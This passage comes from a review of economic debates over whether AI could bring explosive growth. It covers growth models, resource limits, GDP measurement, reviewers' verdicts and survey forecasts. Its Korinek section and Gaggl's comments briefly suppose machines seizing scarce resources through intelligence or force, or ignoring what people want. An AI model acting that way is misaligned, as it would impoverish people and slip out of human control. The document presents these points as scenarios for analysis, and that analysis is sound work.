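Davidson's argument relies on people being able to build up nearly all the inputs to production, but the supply of land is fixed. Erdil and Besiroglu began with the historical record, in which growth sped up about thirtyfold after the agricultural era before population became a limit. They applied a statistical rule for estimating rare events to this single case and got a 40% chance that another limit would appear before growth sped up by another factor of ten. They lowered this estimate after looking for such a limit and not finding one.

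Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Sunlight delivers roughly 1,000 times as much energy as people use, by one of the review's calculations. The table shows how long it would take to reach these limits if land and energy use grew as fast as output.

| Resource | Room for expansion | Years of 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
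| Land for building | 67 times | 16 |
| Energy from sunlight | 1,000 times | 26 |

People could use energy and land more efficiently. According to Besiroglu, the energy needed for each dollar of output has fallen by about 30% in 20 years. But nobody could capture all the sunlight or build on all the land, and most of the unused land is far from where people want to live. He thought computers could tolerate distance better than people do, since it would only slightly delay their communication.

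Ben Jones told Understanding AI that energy efficiency can't improve forever, because of the second law of thermodynamics. The review accepts that physical limits will eventually stop growth, but finds them too distant to matter this century. This seems right for a decade or so of explosive growth, but the calculation doesn't show how quickly anyone could build the power stations. If energy use has to grow by 30% a year, so does the capacity to supply it, which depends on capital investment.

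### How fast people can build capital

Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument for explosive growth, the fast-growing stock of AI workers, depends on what each worker costs to build. With 2019 American data, no improvement in technology and no wear on equipment, their formula for growth is approximately

g = 1,262 × s / c^0.7

where s is the share of output that people save and c is the cost in dollars of the equipment for one AI worker. They estimated c by assuming that AI needs as much computation as a human brain, about 10^15 operations a second, which cost roughly $15,000 in chips. At a saving rate of 20%, the formula gives 30% growth.

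They left out robot bodies because nobody knew what these would cost, though they noted that an industrial robot for jobs such as spot welding costs about $100,000. We can use the formula to estimate how much this omission matters.

| Equipment for one AI worker | Cost | Growth with 20% saving |
|---|---|---|
| Chips ten times cheaper than today's | $1,500 | 151% |
| Chips at the review's estimate | $15,000 | 30% |
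| The same chips and a $100,000 robot | $115,000 | 7% |
| Chips, if the brain does ten times as much computation | $150,000 | 6% |

At present prices, an economy that had to give every AI worker an industrial robot would grow about as fast as a successful developing country. Growth could be faster because many AI workers would not need a body, and mass production should make robots cheaper. Wear also reduces growth. If 30% of equipment wore out each year, people would have to save 40% of output to reach 30% growth.

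Investment also takes time. In an appendix, the review models this with

yearly change in I = η × (s × Y − I)

where I is the investment that actually happens, s × Y is what people want to invest, and η sets how fast one catches up with the other. The typical delay is 1/η years. The table applies the model to an economy that would grow by 30% a year if investment were instant.

| Typical delay | Growth |
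|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| 1 year | 24% |
| 2 years | 21% |
| 3.3 years | 19% |
| 5 years | 16% |

The review works out a case where growth is about 62% of the original rate, and concludes that delays matter less than its other uncertainties. This conclusion is fair if the question is whether growth speeds up a lot, but less convincing for a threshold of 30%, because even a one-year delay takes this economy below it. With a typical delay of 3.3 years, people would have to save twice as much, or capital would have to be twice as productive, to get growth back to 30%.

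Erdil and Besiroglu cite China as evidence that capital can grow quickly. Its output grew by about 10% a year for long periods and by 15% in the best years. Besiroglu adds that production of chips for data centres has at least doubled each year recently, and that Chinese production of electric vehicles has grown by 100% a year or more. These are real examples of rapid growth, but a small industry can expand by taking workers, steel and electricity from the rest of the economy, which the whole economy can't do. China was also catching up with richer countries, so it could copy equipment that already existed.

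Davidson and Hadshar (2025) examine physical production in more detail in *The industrial explosion*. They expect growth to start with AI directing human workers. Physical output would rise roughly tenfold as workers became twice as productive, better-run organisations tripled output, and twice as many people did manual work. Robots would then take over, and they estimate that fully automated factories could copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology. They describe the work as a rough research note.

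Others have tried to calculate the copying rate from input-output tables, which are government records of what each industry buys from every other. Suppose, for illustration, that automated factories worth $100 billion can produce another $100 billion of factories in a year, including all the steel, parts and power this takes. If they make nothing else, they double in a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the tables to estimate the maximum growth rate with current production methods. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* finds that the physical output of a fully automated economy would double roughly every year.

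This is much faster than in the earlier illustration of full automation, where capital took three years to produce its own value. Part of the difference may be that a country's capital includes houses and roads, which factories don't need in order to build more factories. If people also want more houses, total output will grow more slowly. These estimates are useful because they replace guesses about adjustment costs with data on real supply chains. But they describe an economy that has already automated its labour and don't measure how quickly firms adopt AI.

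### Many small obstacles

In their 2023 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Clancy and Besiroglu defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, sustained for a decade or more. For income per person in the United States, this means about 20% a year. Clancy, then a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, put the probability of explosive growth at 10–20% if AI could do most or all human tasks. Besiroglu put it at 65%, although he said at the end that anything from 25% to 75% was reasonable.

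Besiroglu's main reason was that AI could restart the ideas feedback loop. Clancy accepted that growth models imply this, and when he shared the debate in *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?*, he described the claim as a consequence of some fairly mainstream models. But he doubted that the models were reliable so far outside the conditions economists built them to explain.

Clancy predicted that "a billion little bottlenecks" would slow automation down. AI might have to learn some jobs at the pace of a human apprentice, because nobody has recorded how to do them. Crops take time to grow, and builders need planning permission. In the United States, carmakers usually have to sell through dealers, and new drugs need clinical trials. Some work, such as advertising against a rival or fighting over patents, might use a lot of AI without making the economy more productive. He didn't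 think any one of these would prevent explosive growth, but he expected them to add up.

Besiroglu answered that AI would also weaken many of the obstacles. Engineers could launch dozens of rocket designs at once instead of waiting for each to fail, and simulations could replace some drug tests. Large profits would give people a reason to remove whatever held growth back. Clancy found these answers speculative. Past automation had also created strong incentives to automate the remaining work, he said, yet growth had stayed at about 2%. He added that such political arguments assume that AI is already very powerful. If it turned out to be less useful, people would gain less money from changing the rules, and the rules would be more likely to stay in place.

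They disagreed about how strongly the obstacles are correlated, and Erdil and Besiroglu later relied on the same correlation. If AI's usefulness largely determines whether the obstacles fall, they will tend to all fall or all remain, and a probability near one half is reasonable. If each has its own cause, such as a licensing board in one industry and a growing season in another, overcoming some does little to remove the rest. The history of automation supports Clancy's view, but no past technology could do most human work. He proposed that they meet again once income per person had tripled, which would take about 55 years at 2% growth and six at 20%.

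## What measured output would show

Clancy's proposal to wait until income per person has tripled depends on the statistics recording the change. Korinek began his review of the 2021 report by asking what was supposed to grow. GWP counts final goods, which are things people consume, such as food, and capital goods that last several years, such as a server farm. It leaves out intermediate goods, which firms use up in making something else, because the price of the finished product already includes them.

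An AI system's server farm enters GWP when someone builds it, but most of what the system uses from day to day, including energy and maintenance, is intermediate input, which GWP does not count separately. Korinek therefore thought AI might take off while measured output in the human economy stagnated, and he called this one of his central scenarios. He told Davidson that a question about 30% growth covered an important part of the subject but missed this possibility.

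### Two islands

Korinek imagined two islands trading with each other, one inhabited by humans and the other by AIs. The humans sell oil, and their technology hardly improves. The AIs sell remarkable services, and their technology doubles every year. But these services make up only a small part of what the humans consume, and the humans also pay more for energy each year. A statistician on the human island would measure a modest rise in "human GDP", while one on the AI island would see "AI GDP" nearly double every year. Korinek saw no reason why this couldn't continue indefinitely.

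Suppose, for example, that people spend 2% of their income on AI services and 8% on energy. If their use of AI services doubles in a year, that adds about 2 percentage points to their consumption growth. If higher energy prices make them use 15% less energy, that subtracts 1.2 points. With nothing else changed, their consumption grows by 0.8%. If they had to use 30% less energy, their consumption would shrink by 0.4%, even though their use of AI services had doubled.

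But the humans in the example are selling the oil, so a higher price also raises their income. Suppose they own ten barrels, use four and sell six. If the price doubles, they can still use four and buy twice as many AI services with the money from the other six. People who own no oil can lose, but humans as a group become poorer only if much of the energy belongs to someone else.

Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, had already set out a formal model in which this could happen. It treats humans and machines alike, as entities that supply labour and absorb resources to maintain, improve or multiply themselves:

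X^h + X^m = Y = F(A^h × L^h, A^m × L^m, T)

X^h and X^m are the resources that humans and machines absorb, and they add up to total output, Y. L is the labour each group supplies, A is its productivity, and T is a resource in fixed supply, such as land or energy. Unproductive machines compete with people for resources, but if machines are productive enough, having more of them can support more people.

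How people and machines divide output depends partly on ownership. Machines might start with some property, or accumulate it faster because they are more productive or more patient. They might also gain resources outside the market, through superior intelligence or force. None of this requires them to be conscious. The Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, which summarizes this research, describes the danger as a modern version of Malthus, in which ordinary people fall below subsistence as machines take a growing share of scarce resources.

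The model also explains why the two islands would report different growth rates. The goods and services people buy take more human labour to produce than those machines buy, so the prices machines pay fall relative to the prices people pay. Suppose both groups spend 5% more than last year. If the prices people pay have risen by 3%, their real growth is about 2%. If the prices machines pay have fallen by 40%, their real growth is 75%.

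### What this does to the 30% claim

Davidson defined explosive growth in terms of gross world product, which matches neither of Korinek's measures. It includes both everything people consume and investment in AI. Korinek notes in his slides that conventional economics treats what machines absorb as investment, which counts as output. His objection therefore depends on how an AI economy divides its resources between building equipment and running it.

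In the illustration below, people start by consuming 80 units of output and investing 20 in AI equipment. Consumption then grows by 2% a year and investment by 60%, with relative prices unchanged.

| Year | Human consumption | Investment in AI equipment | GWP | GWP growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 14% |
| 3 | 85 | 82 | 167 | 30% |
| 5 | 88 | 210 | 298 | 43% |

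Growth passes Davidson's threshold after three years, when people are consuming only 6% more than at the start. If the extra resources had instead gone into electricity for AI systems whose work nobody bought, GWP would have grown by only about 2% a year. So GWP growth doesn't reliably show how much richer people have become or how much effect AI has had.

The second possibility is more awkward for Open Philanthropy because strong economic grounds for expecting 3% growth would count against transformative AI in Cotra's sense without ruling out AI systems that control most of the world's energy. A funder worried about AI would surely want to know about such systems.

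Korinek's objection is weaker against the growth models themselves. In those models, people own the machines and consume or reinvest whatever the machines produce, so measured output grows along with the AI economy. The two diverge only if machines come to use resources for their own purposes, or if people run them for purposes that never lead to a final product.

Korinek has since discussed measured growth in more conventional terms. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?* (2026), he said that growth might reach double digits if AI could improve itself and robots automated much more physical work. He also defended GDP as a guide to whether an economy is improving from year to year, because the other things people care about don't change that quickly. That defence is weakest in the kind of transition he was describing. He added that GDP could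 keep growing without any humans, though under the accounting in his 2021 review it would then consist only of investment.

### How much people can consume

Gaggl's ceiling of $4 billion a year on what one person could consume raises a different problem, since he assumed that people would own all the output and that their consumption would be the only reason to produce more. The ceiling is about 174,000 times his figure for average world income, $23,038, so at 30% growth the number of years n needed to reach it is given by

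1.3^n = 174,000, so n = ln(174,000) / ln(1.3) = 12.06 / 0.262 = 46

Population growth makes little difference to how soon everyone could reach the ceiling. Gaggl cited an estimate that the earth can support 15 billion people, and even that many could all reach it in less than 50 years. With 100 billion people it would take about 56.

The ceiling is very rough, since Gaggl based it on Bill Gates's wealth, most of which Gates presumably didn't consume. But because growth compounds, a different ceiling wouldn't change the number of years much.

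| Most that one person can consume in a year | Years at 30% growth | Years at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 14 | 190 |
| $40 million | 28 | 377 |
| $4 billion | 46 | 609 |

Even the lowest ceiling allows 14 years of explosive growth, enough to meet Davidson's definition. The calculation is much better evidence against growth that accelerates forever than against explosive growth. Gaggl used it that way, asking what the point of further AI research would be once everyone had reached the ceiling.

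Davidson's reply, that better technology could keep raising consumption with fixed resources, also depends on measurement. A better medicine may need no more material than the one it replaces, but the improvement would appear as growth only if statisticians recorded it as a larger quantity of medicine.

Gaggl also wondered whether people would stay in charge. If AI produced the new ideas, it might at some point ignore what people wanted and pursue things other than growth. Human satiation would then no longer limit production, but much of what the AI did might not count as final output, the same problem Korinek raised.

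Demand could also fall short because people have too little money. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Imas asks who would buy the extra output if AI automated most work and wages collapsed. If firms expected weak sales, they might stop investing, and output could fall below what the economy could produce.

### Free services and falling prices

In the VoxTalks Economics interview *Will AI transform economic growth?*, Korinek pointed out that GDP leaves out the value people get from digital services beyond what they pay. Someone might pay $20 a month for an AI assistant and refuse to give it up for less than $200, but GDP includes only the $20. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues have proposed a measure called GDP-B, based on surveys of how much money people would accept to give up such products. If AI services are worth far more than they cost, such a measure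 would show faster growth than GDP does.

Falling prices can hide growth too. If people keep spending 2% of their income on AI services while the price halves, they are buying twice as much, which adds about 2 percentage points to growth. If statisticians mistook the better service for the old one at the old price, they would record no increase. If someone asks a free chatbot a question instead of paying a lawyer $300, measured output falls by $300 even if the advice is just as good.

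All three errors would make measured growth too low, but they would have to be enormous to hide explosive growth. Ten years of 30% growth multiplies output by nearly 14, while ten years of 3% growth raises it by about a third. If statisticians reported 3% growth throughout a decade of 30% growth, they would be missing about nine tenths of the economy by the end.

### When new goods slow measured growth

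Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, considers a more fundamental problem that better statistics wouldn't solve. Real growth, like the productivity growth in Vollrath's argument, is an average weighted by spending. It consistently measures how well off people are only if everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending in the same proportions however rich they become. But rich people spend a smaller share of their income on basic food than poor people do.

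Trammell imagines an economy that produces only food, with output growing by 5% a year. Someone then invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows by 1% a year. People are better off, because they have as much food as before and music as well. But as food becomes abundant, they spend a growing share of their income on music, and measured growth falls from 5% towards 1%.

The level of real GDP also depends on the order of events. Suppose quartets take half of all spending for 20 years, so that growth averages 3% and output rises 1.8-fold. If the musicians then retire, measured output can only fall from that level. In an economy that never had quartets, measured output would have risen 2.7-fold, although people in both economies end up with the same food.

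This resembles Baumol's cost disease, but it can happen even when machines do all the work. Vollrath's slow-growing products were ones that AI failed to improve, whereas Trammell's are new ones that AI may have made possible. Trammell suggests two reasons why output of new goods might grow slowly. Researchers have to divide their efforts among more products, and firms that learn by producing learn less while they make only small quantities.

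In his most extreme example, productivity for each good eventually becomes infinite and the good becomes free, as digital copies of *The Canterbury Tales* more or less have. By then, people have moved their spending to newer goods that are still scarce. The table applies his formulas to goods at different distances from becoming free.

| Years until the good is free | Growth in its quantity, per year | Spending on it, compared with the good in the first row |
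|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 289% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 434% | 66% |
| 0.01 | 2,171% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 14,476% | 2% |

Multiplying the last two columns gives the same number in every row. Each good's growth explodes, but spending on it shrinks just fast enough to keep its contribution to total growth constant. Total growth therefore stays at 400% a year for ever. The 400% figure has no significance, because Trammell chose the equations to make the point as sharply as possible. They show that total growth needn't accelerate even if production of every existing good explodes, but they don't show that this is likely.

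Trammell doesn't think it is a reason to expect slow growth. If robots could make everything, including more robots, he thinks it natural to expect growth millions of times faster than today's, since some animals, such as octopuses, can multiply 250,000-fold in a year. He sees about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources or the human touch, permanently keeps growth below about ten times its present rate. If nothing does, he sees a one-in-four chance that growth peaks below that level anyway. Together, these give a one-in-two chance that growth never reaches that level.

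Trammell, an economist who takes full automation seriously, gives a median forecast of ten times the present growth rate. That is about 30% a year, almost exactly Davidson's threshold. The two forecasts aren't directly comparable, because Trammell doesn't require the growth to happen by 2100 and counts a peak only if it lasts long enough for output to grow about tenfold.

If governments outlawed paid human work and the renting of beaches, these bottlenecks on his list would disappear from the statistics and measured growth would explode again, although people would be worse off. He therefore recommends different measures for different questions, such as energy use to track how fast civilisation is using up the universe's resources. To measure how well off people are, he prefers an index he is developing with Chad Jones, which combines interest rates with the amount people will pay to reduce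 their risk of dying.

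## How much credibility the modelling earned among economists

Trammell and Vollrath both reviewed Davidson's 2021 report. Trammell's median forecast now has growth peaking at about ten times its present rate, close to Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. Vollrath rejected the report's main estimate and put the chance of explosive growth in output at about zero. He evidently still thought the report worth the effort, because he answered the funder's questions at length and then argued the points with Davidson by email.

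An economist could separately accept that Davidson's work was competent enough to argue with, that growth would become much faster if AI could do all human work, and that his probabilities were reasonable. The claim about full automation takes AI's abilities as given, so growth theory goes a long way towards settling it. Judging the probabilities also requires a forecast of AI progress and a view on everything the models leave out.

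### What the reviewers granted

The table sorts four academic economists by what they granted in their reviews.

| Reviewer | Is the work worth engaging with? | Would full automation bring much faster growth? | Are the probabilities reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Jones | Yes: "admirably clear" | Possibly, if AI can automate everything | No: 30% growth is "very unlikely" |
| Vollrath | Yes | 20% chance of explosive growth in productivity, about zero in output | No |
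| Gaggl | Yes | Yes, at least for a time | Yes: "quite reasonable" |
| Korinek | Yes: "a useful contribution to the debate" | Yes, if accumulable inputs have increasing returns | Gave no figure |

Jones declined to give a probability, so it is hard to tell how much he and Davidson disagreed. Davidson's lower bound was 10%, which is twice as high as "very unlikely" if that means 5%, and a hundred times as high if it means 0.1%. Jones accepted that AI could in theory speed up growth by automating all production or greatly expanding research, but he doubted that it would do either.

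Vollrath accepted more of the theory than his estimate of zero suggests. He thought the report's best argument was that AI could automate research. In the usual models, productivity growth depends on how fast research effort grows, and he assumed the number of human researchers could grow by at most 2% a year. If AI did the research and the stock of AI grew by 20% a year, productivity would grow about ten times as fast, even with ideas getting harder to find. He expected little of this growth to show up in output, because people would work and invest less and spend more on things AI couldn't improve.

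Vollrath also thought Davidson had put the burden of proof in the wrong place by treating accelerating growth as the default and asking what might prevent it. He gave the example of his daughter, who tripled in weight in her first year and would have weighed 2.7 billion pounds at 18 if she had kept growing at that rate. Biology explains why she didn't, and he likewise trusted growth theory over extrapolation. He wanted Davidson to start from growth of 1–4% a year and ask what could change it. Davidson replied that he had meant to set two historical trends against each other, and he edited the abstract to make this clearer.

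Of the four, only Gaggl endorsed Davidson's overall assessment. He did so loosely, calling it reasonable given the existing evidence and some speculation.

Hammond, who was not part of the funder's review, called Davidson's report and Erdil and Besiroglu's review "useful as thought experiments but limited methodologically" in an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation. Part of his complaint applies to growth economics in general. He quoted the economist David Deming on a dispute over how much of the income gap between countries comes from differences in skills. The answer ranges from 0 to 100%, depending on what economists assume about the production function. If standard models can give such different answers about existing data, an analyst who uses them correctly may still produce an unreliable forecast for 2100.

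### Revisions, co-authors and citations

In seven hours, Gaggl had time to read the main report, which Davidson puts at about 30 pages, and think hard about it, but not to check every model in the long appendices. Jones and Vollrath both wrote again after Davidson answered their first comments, which economists are unlikely to do for work they consider worthless.

The reviews also changed the report. Davidson noted three revisions in response to Korinek's review: the more general condition about accumulable inputs, a warning that all the growth models might omit something important, and a clearer distinction between exogenous and endogenous growth. None addressed Korinek's opening question about what GWP measures, although Davidson told Jones that he wanted to say more about it in future. He also told Jones he was less inclined to rely on the historical tenfold rise. These concessions concerned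 his arguments, and he did not revise his probability of explosive growth in the published exchanges with Jones and Vollrath.

Co-authorship is better evidence of respect, because economists put their reputations behind a joint paper. Korinek reviewed Davidson's draft in 2021, and by 2026 he and Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, had written a paper on automated research with Davidson and Houlden. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites it as a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which circulates much of American economists' new work before journals referee it. Korinek and Halperin evidently regard Davidson as a capable modeller, but their paper doesn't commit them to his 2021 probabilities or his 2023 dates.

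Citations of the three reports themselves are harder to find. At least two later works in economics, both by researchers at Epoch, build directly on them. Erdil and Besiroglu's review starts from Davidson's 2021 analysis, and *GATE* adapts his 2023 simulation. On the podcast Hear This Idea, Besiroglu called Roodman's paper his favourite empirical work on growth theory.

Other authors cite later work instead. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites Trammell and Korinek's survey and Erdil and Besiroglu's review when summarising the case for explosive growth, but none of the three Open Philanthropy reports. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) takes its scenario of 30% growth from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had reviewed Davidson's report five years earlier. The idea of 30% growth therefore appears in economic writing,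 but often without Davidson's name or arguments.

No journal appears to have refereed any of the three reports. Open Philanthropy published them itself, and only Roodman's working paper is listed in an economics index. There is no sign that an economics conference invited Roodman or Davidson to present them.

### The limits of invited review

Open Philanthropy chose its own reviewers, without the independent editor who selects referees and can reject a paper at a journal. The reviewers could criticise the report but not block it. According to the questions Open Philanthropy sent to Korinek, Davidson was likely to work towards publication unless someone raised a "game-changing" consideration. Economists who thought the project absurd were also less likely to spend a day reviewing it, so the published reviews probably overstate how seriously the profession took the question.

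The review process was more open than a journal's in one respect. Anyone can read Jones's objections and Vollrath's estimate of zero next to Davidson's replies, while journals seldom publish hostile referees' reports.

Open Philanthropy also paid for much of the later work. It employed Clancy, supported Erdil and Besiroglu, and funded the survey by Karger and colleagues. This is less worrying because the results did not always favour explosive growth. Clancy argued the sceptical side, and the economists in the survey expected growth far below 30%.

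Most economists didn't respond to the reports at all. On Hear This Idea, Besiroglu said that economics was "dropping the ball" on AI, and he suggested several reasons:

- Economists refuse to consider AI that could do most human work, and they don't defer to AI researchers about what the technology will be able to do.
- They treat today's language models as the finished product.
- They have often had to explain why a new technology won't transform growth. He thought they were nearly always right about this, and had become too quick to dismiss the exception.
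- The best data cover about 50 years of steady growth, which they treat almost as a physical law.
- They prefer to predict the direction of an effect and dislike predicting its size.

The interviewer added that economists might fear for their reputations if such a strange prediction failed, and Besiroglu agreed.

These explanations are plausible, but Besiroglu had written on the subject himself and was disappointed by its reception. His own estimates also give economists some reason to distrust numbers of this kind, though he was speaking loosely in a conversation. He put the chance of explosive growth at about three quarters if AI can replace most workers, and at close to 80% overall. If he thought such AI was 90% likely this century, the chance of explosive growth through it would be only about 68%. The total would reach about 78% only if explosive growth were certain without such AI.

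### Acemoglu's estimate and its rivals

The best-known sceptical estimate, from Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), fits Besiroglu's complaint that economists study AI as it is now. To estimate how much AI would add to productivity over ten years, Acemoglu started with the share of tasks that current AI could affect, narrowed it to those that firms could profitably automate within the decade, and multiplied that share by the average cost saving.

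Suppose that AI could affect tasks worth 20% of output, that a quarter of these are worth automating within ten years, and that doing so cuts their cost by 14%. The gain in productivity is

0.20 × 0.25 × 0.14 = 0.007

or 0.7% over the decade. These round numbers reproduce Acemoglu's result, which Karger and colleagues give as about 0.07 percentage points a year. Output rises somewhat more than productivity because firms also invest more. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* puts the midpoint of his estimates for GDP at 1.25% over ten years.

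Other economists have made different assumptions and found larger effects. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) varied how quickly firms adopt AI and how many tasks they can profitably automate. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) modelled differences between industries, including the drag from those that use little AI. In 2025, the OECD published estimates for countries highly exposed to AI, and Arnon (2025) used the Wharton Budget Model to project American output. The table gives their results as Karger and colleagues report them, with ten-year totals calculated from yearly rates where necessary.

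| Estimate | Points added to yearly productivity growth | Gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | 0.7% |
| Arnon | 0.15 | 1.5% |
| Filippucci, Gal and Schief | 0.25–0.6 | 2.5–6% |
| OECD | 0.4–1.3 | 4–14% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.5–1.3 | 5–14% |

The largest figure is almost 20 times Acemoglu's, but it would only raise growth from 2% a year to about 3.3%. A modest change in assumptions explains much of this range. In the illustration, if three quarters of the affected tasks were worth automating and the saving were 40%, the gain over the decade would be 6% instead of 0.7%.

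None of these estimates contradicts Davidson's claim about full automation, because they cover only what something like present AI would do over the next decade or so. Acemoglu's method also wouldn't work for full automation, since multiplying a share by a saving is accurate only for small changes. If the cost of producing everything fell by 90%, the same resources would produce ten times as much, but the multiplication would give a gain of only 90%.

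*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) makes a related criticism, that Acemoglu's approach treats AI as a one-time change in production and ignores its slow effects on what society knows. The paper warns that AI might erode human knowledge, which would lower growth. Acemoglu's approach also leaves out Davidson's ideas feedback loop, a slow effect that would raise growth. Aghion and Bunel say the gains they estimate will probably be temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas, so they allow for the mechanism Davidson relies on.

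Economists who assume more capable AI than Acemoglu does get much higher growth estimates. Karger and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Korinek, who models an economy where AI can do the work of most people and finds that productivity growth could exceed 18% a year. His result and Acemoglu's can both be correct, because the two economists assume very different technologies.

### What economists predicted when asked

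Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists what would happen if AI became extremely capable. They also surveyed 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the economists received $100 an hour.

Respondents first forecast average American GDP growth for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, then forecast it again assuming that AI progress by 2030 had been slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, costs no more and is just as reliable. It can do years of research in months or days, and robots can assist in any home or factory. The scenarios described what AI could do, and respondents had to judge how fast people would adopt it.

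| Group | Median growth, 2045–2049 | Median if AI progress is rapid | Median 10th to 90th percentile if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI industry and policy | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Economists expected growth to rise by one percentage point even if machines had been better than people at most work for 15 years or more. People working on AI expected a larger rise, but their median forecast was also far below 30%. This is the best evidence that most economists don't accept the claim about full automation as a forecast, even if they accept the models behind it.

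Davidson discounted the 2018 survey because its respondents had heard nothing about advanced AI. The new survey also weakens that defence, since its respondents read detailed descriptions of advanced AI and their medians stayed low. His complaint that the earlier survey had no questions about extreme outcomes still partly applies, because Karger and colleagues asked only for 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles and stopped at 2050.

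The economists put little weight on very fast growth. They gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14%. Karger and colleagues combined the economists' growth forecasts for that scenario into one distribution, whose 90th percentile for the late 2040s was 8.4%. The scenario therefore adds roughly 1.4 percentage points (10% of 14%) to their chance of growth above 8.4%. The chance of 30% growth must be smaller still. Davidson's estimate covers another 50 years, so the two estimates could differ and both be reasonable.

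The economists' reasons were much like those of Jones and Clancy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, reports that many expected long delays before firms used AI well, as with electricity and personal computers. Others mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Several doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. The economists agreed that AI had the most potential to raise GDP through research and development, which was also the argument Vollrath found strongest.

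These results count against Besiroglu's main explanation. Economists gave a 61% probability to moderate or rapid progress by 2030, about the same as people working on AI, so they weren't dismissing the technology. Karger and colleagues also found that most of the disagreement about long-run growth came from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different views of how fast AI would improve. Besiroglu had suggested that OpenAI could persuade economists by building GPT-5. It was out by the time the survey began, and the median forecast for American growth was still 2.5%.

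Another of their answers gives Besiroglu some support. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected 55% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with about 62% now. If most adults still have jobs, AI hasn't replaced human labour in the way Davidson's argument requires. The medians don't show whether respondents had good reasons to expect this, such as slow adoption or a preference for human service, or hadn't fully accepted the premise.

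The sample is also less representative than its size suggests. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 economists and AI specialists, but only 147 (3%) completed the survey, and they later excluded some of these responses. The economists who took part were younger and less often cited than those invited, and only two came from the group of especially well-known economists. The researchers adjusted the results for experience and location but couldn't adjust for interest in AI. If that interest made people more likely to take part, economists as a whole may be even more sceptical than those who responded.

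The Clark Center, which regularly polls leading economists, asked in 2025 whether AI would substantially raise growth over the next decade. According to Karger and colleagues, most agreed that it would raise productivity but were unsure by how much. Their summary is consistent with the survey, but the survey provides little evidence about economists' views on explosive growth.

### Who could judge the claims about AI

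Davidson's estimate also depends on when AI will be able to replace people in most jobs, which skill in growth modelling doesn't help predict. For this he drew on AI forecasting work, including a report by his colleague Joe Carlsmith on how much computing power matches the human brain. The forecasts he used differ enough to move the probability of explosive growth between 5% and 23% on their own.

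Open Philanthropy didn't ask the economists to check how likely human-level AI is by 2100. The questions on Korinek's review are all about growth. Vollrath was asked for the probability of explosive growth if AI can already replace people in all tasks, so his 20% and his zero don't measure how likely such AI is.

Ben Jones doubted that machine learning could come close to general cognitive work, a view that looks much less plausible now. His judgement about bottlenecks may still be right, since it draws on a different kind of expertise. Korinek and Trammell were better placed than most because they specialised in the economics of AI, but they too had to rely on others for forecasts of the technology. Garfinkel and Shulman, who also reviewed drafts, knew more about AI but weren't growth economists.

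Besiroglu thought economists should simply defer to AI researchers, but they would then have to choose between very different answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a large survey of experts whose median dates were 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires people to put the technology to use. In a survey only a year earlier, the dates were 2060 and 2164. An economist who relied on the 2047 date would find Davidson's 30% chance of capable AI by 2100 cautious, while one who relied on the 2116 date would, if anything, expect full automation after 2100, when Davidson's forecast ends.

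Growth economists could judge even less of the 2023 simulation, because its result depends most on how much computing power full automation needs, a number that growth theory doesn't provide.
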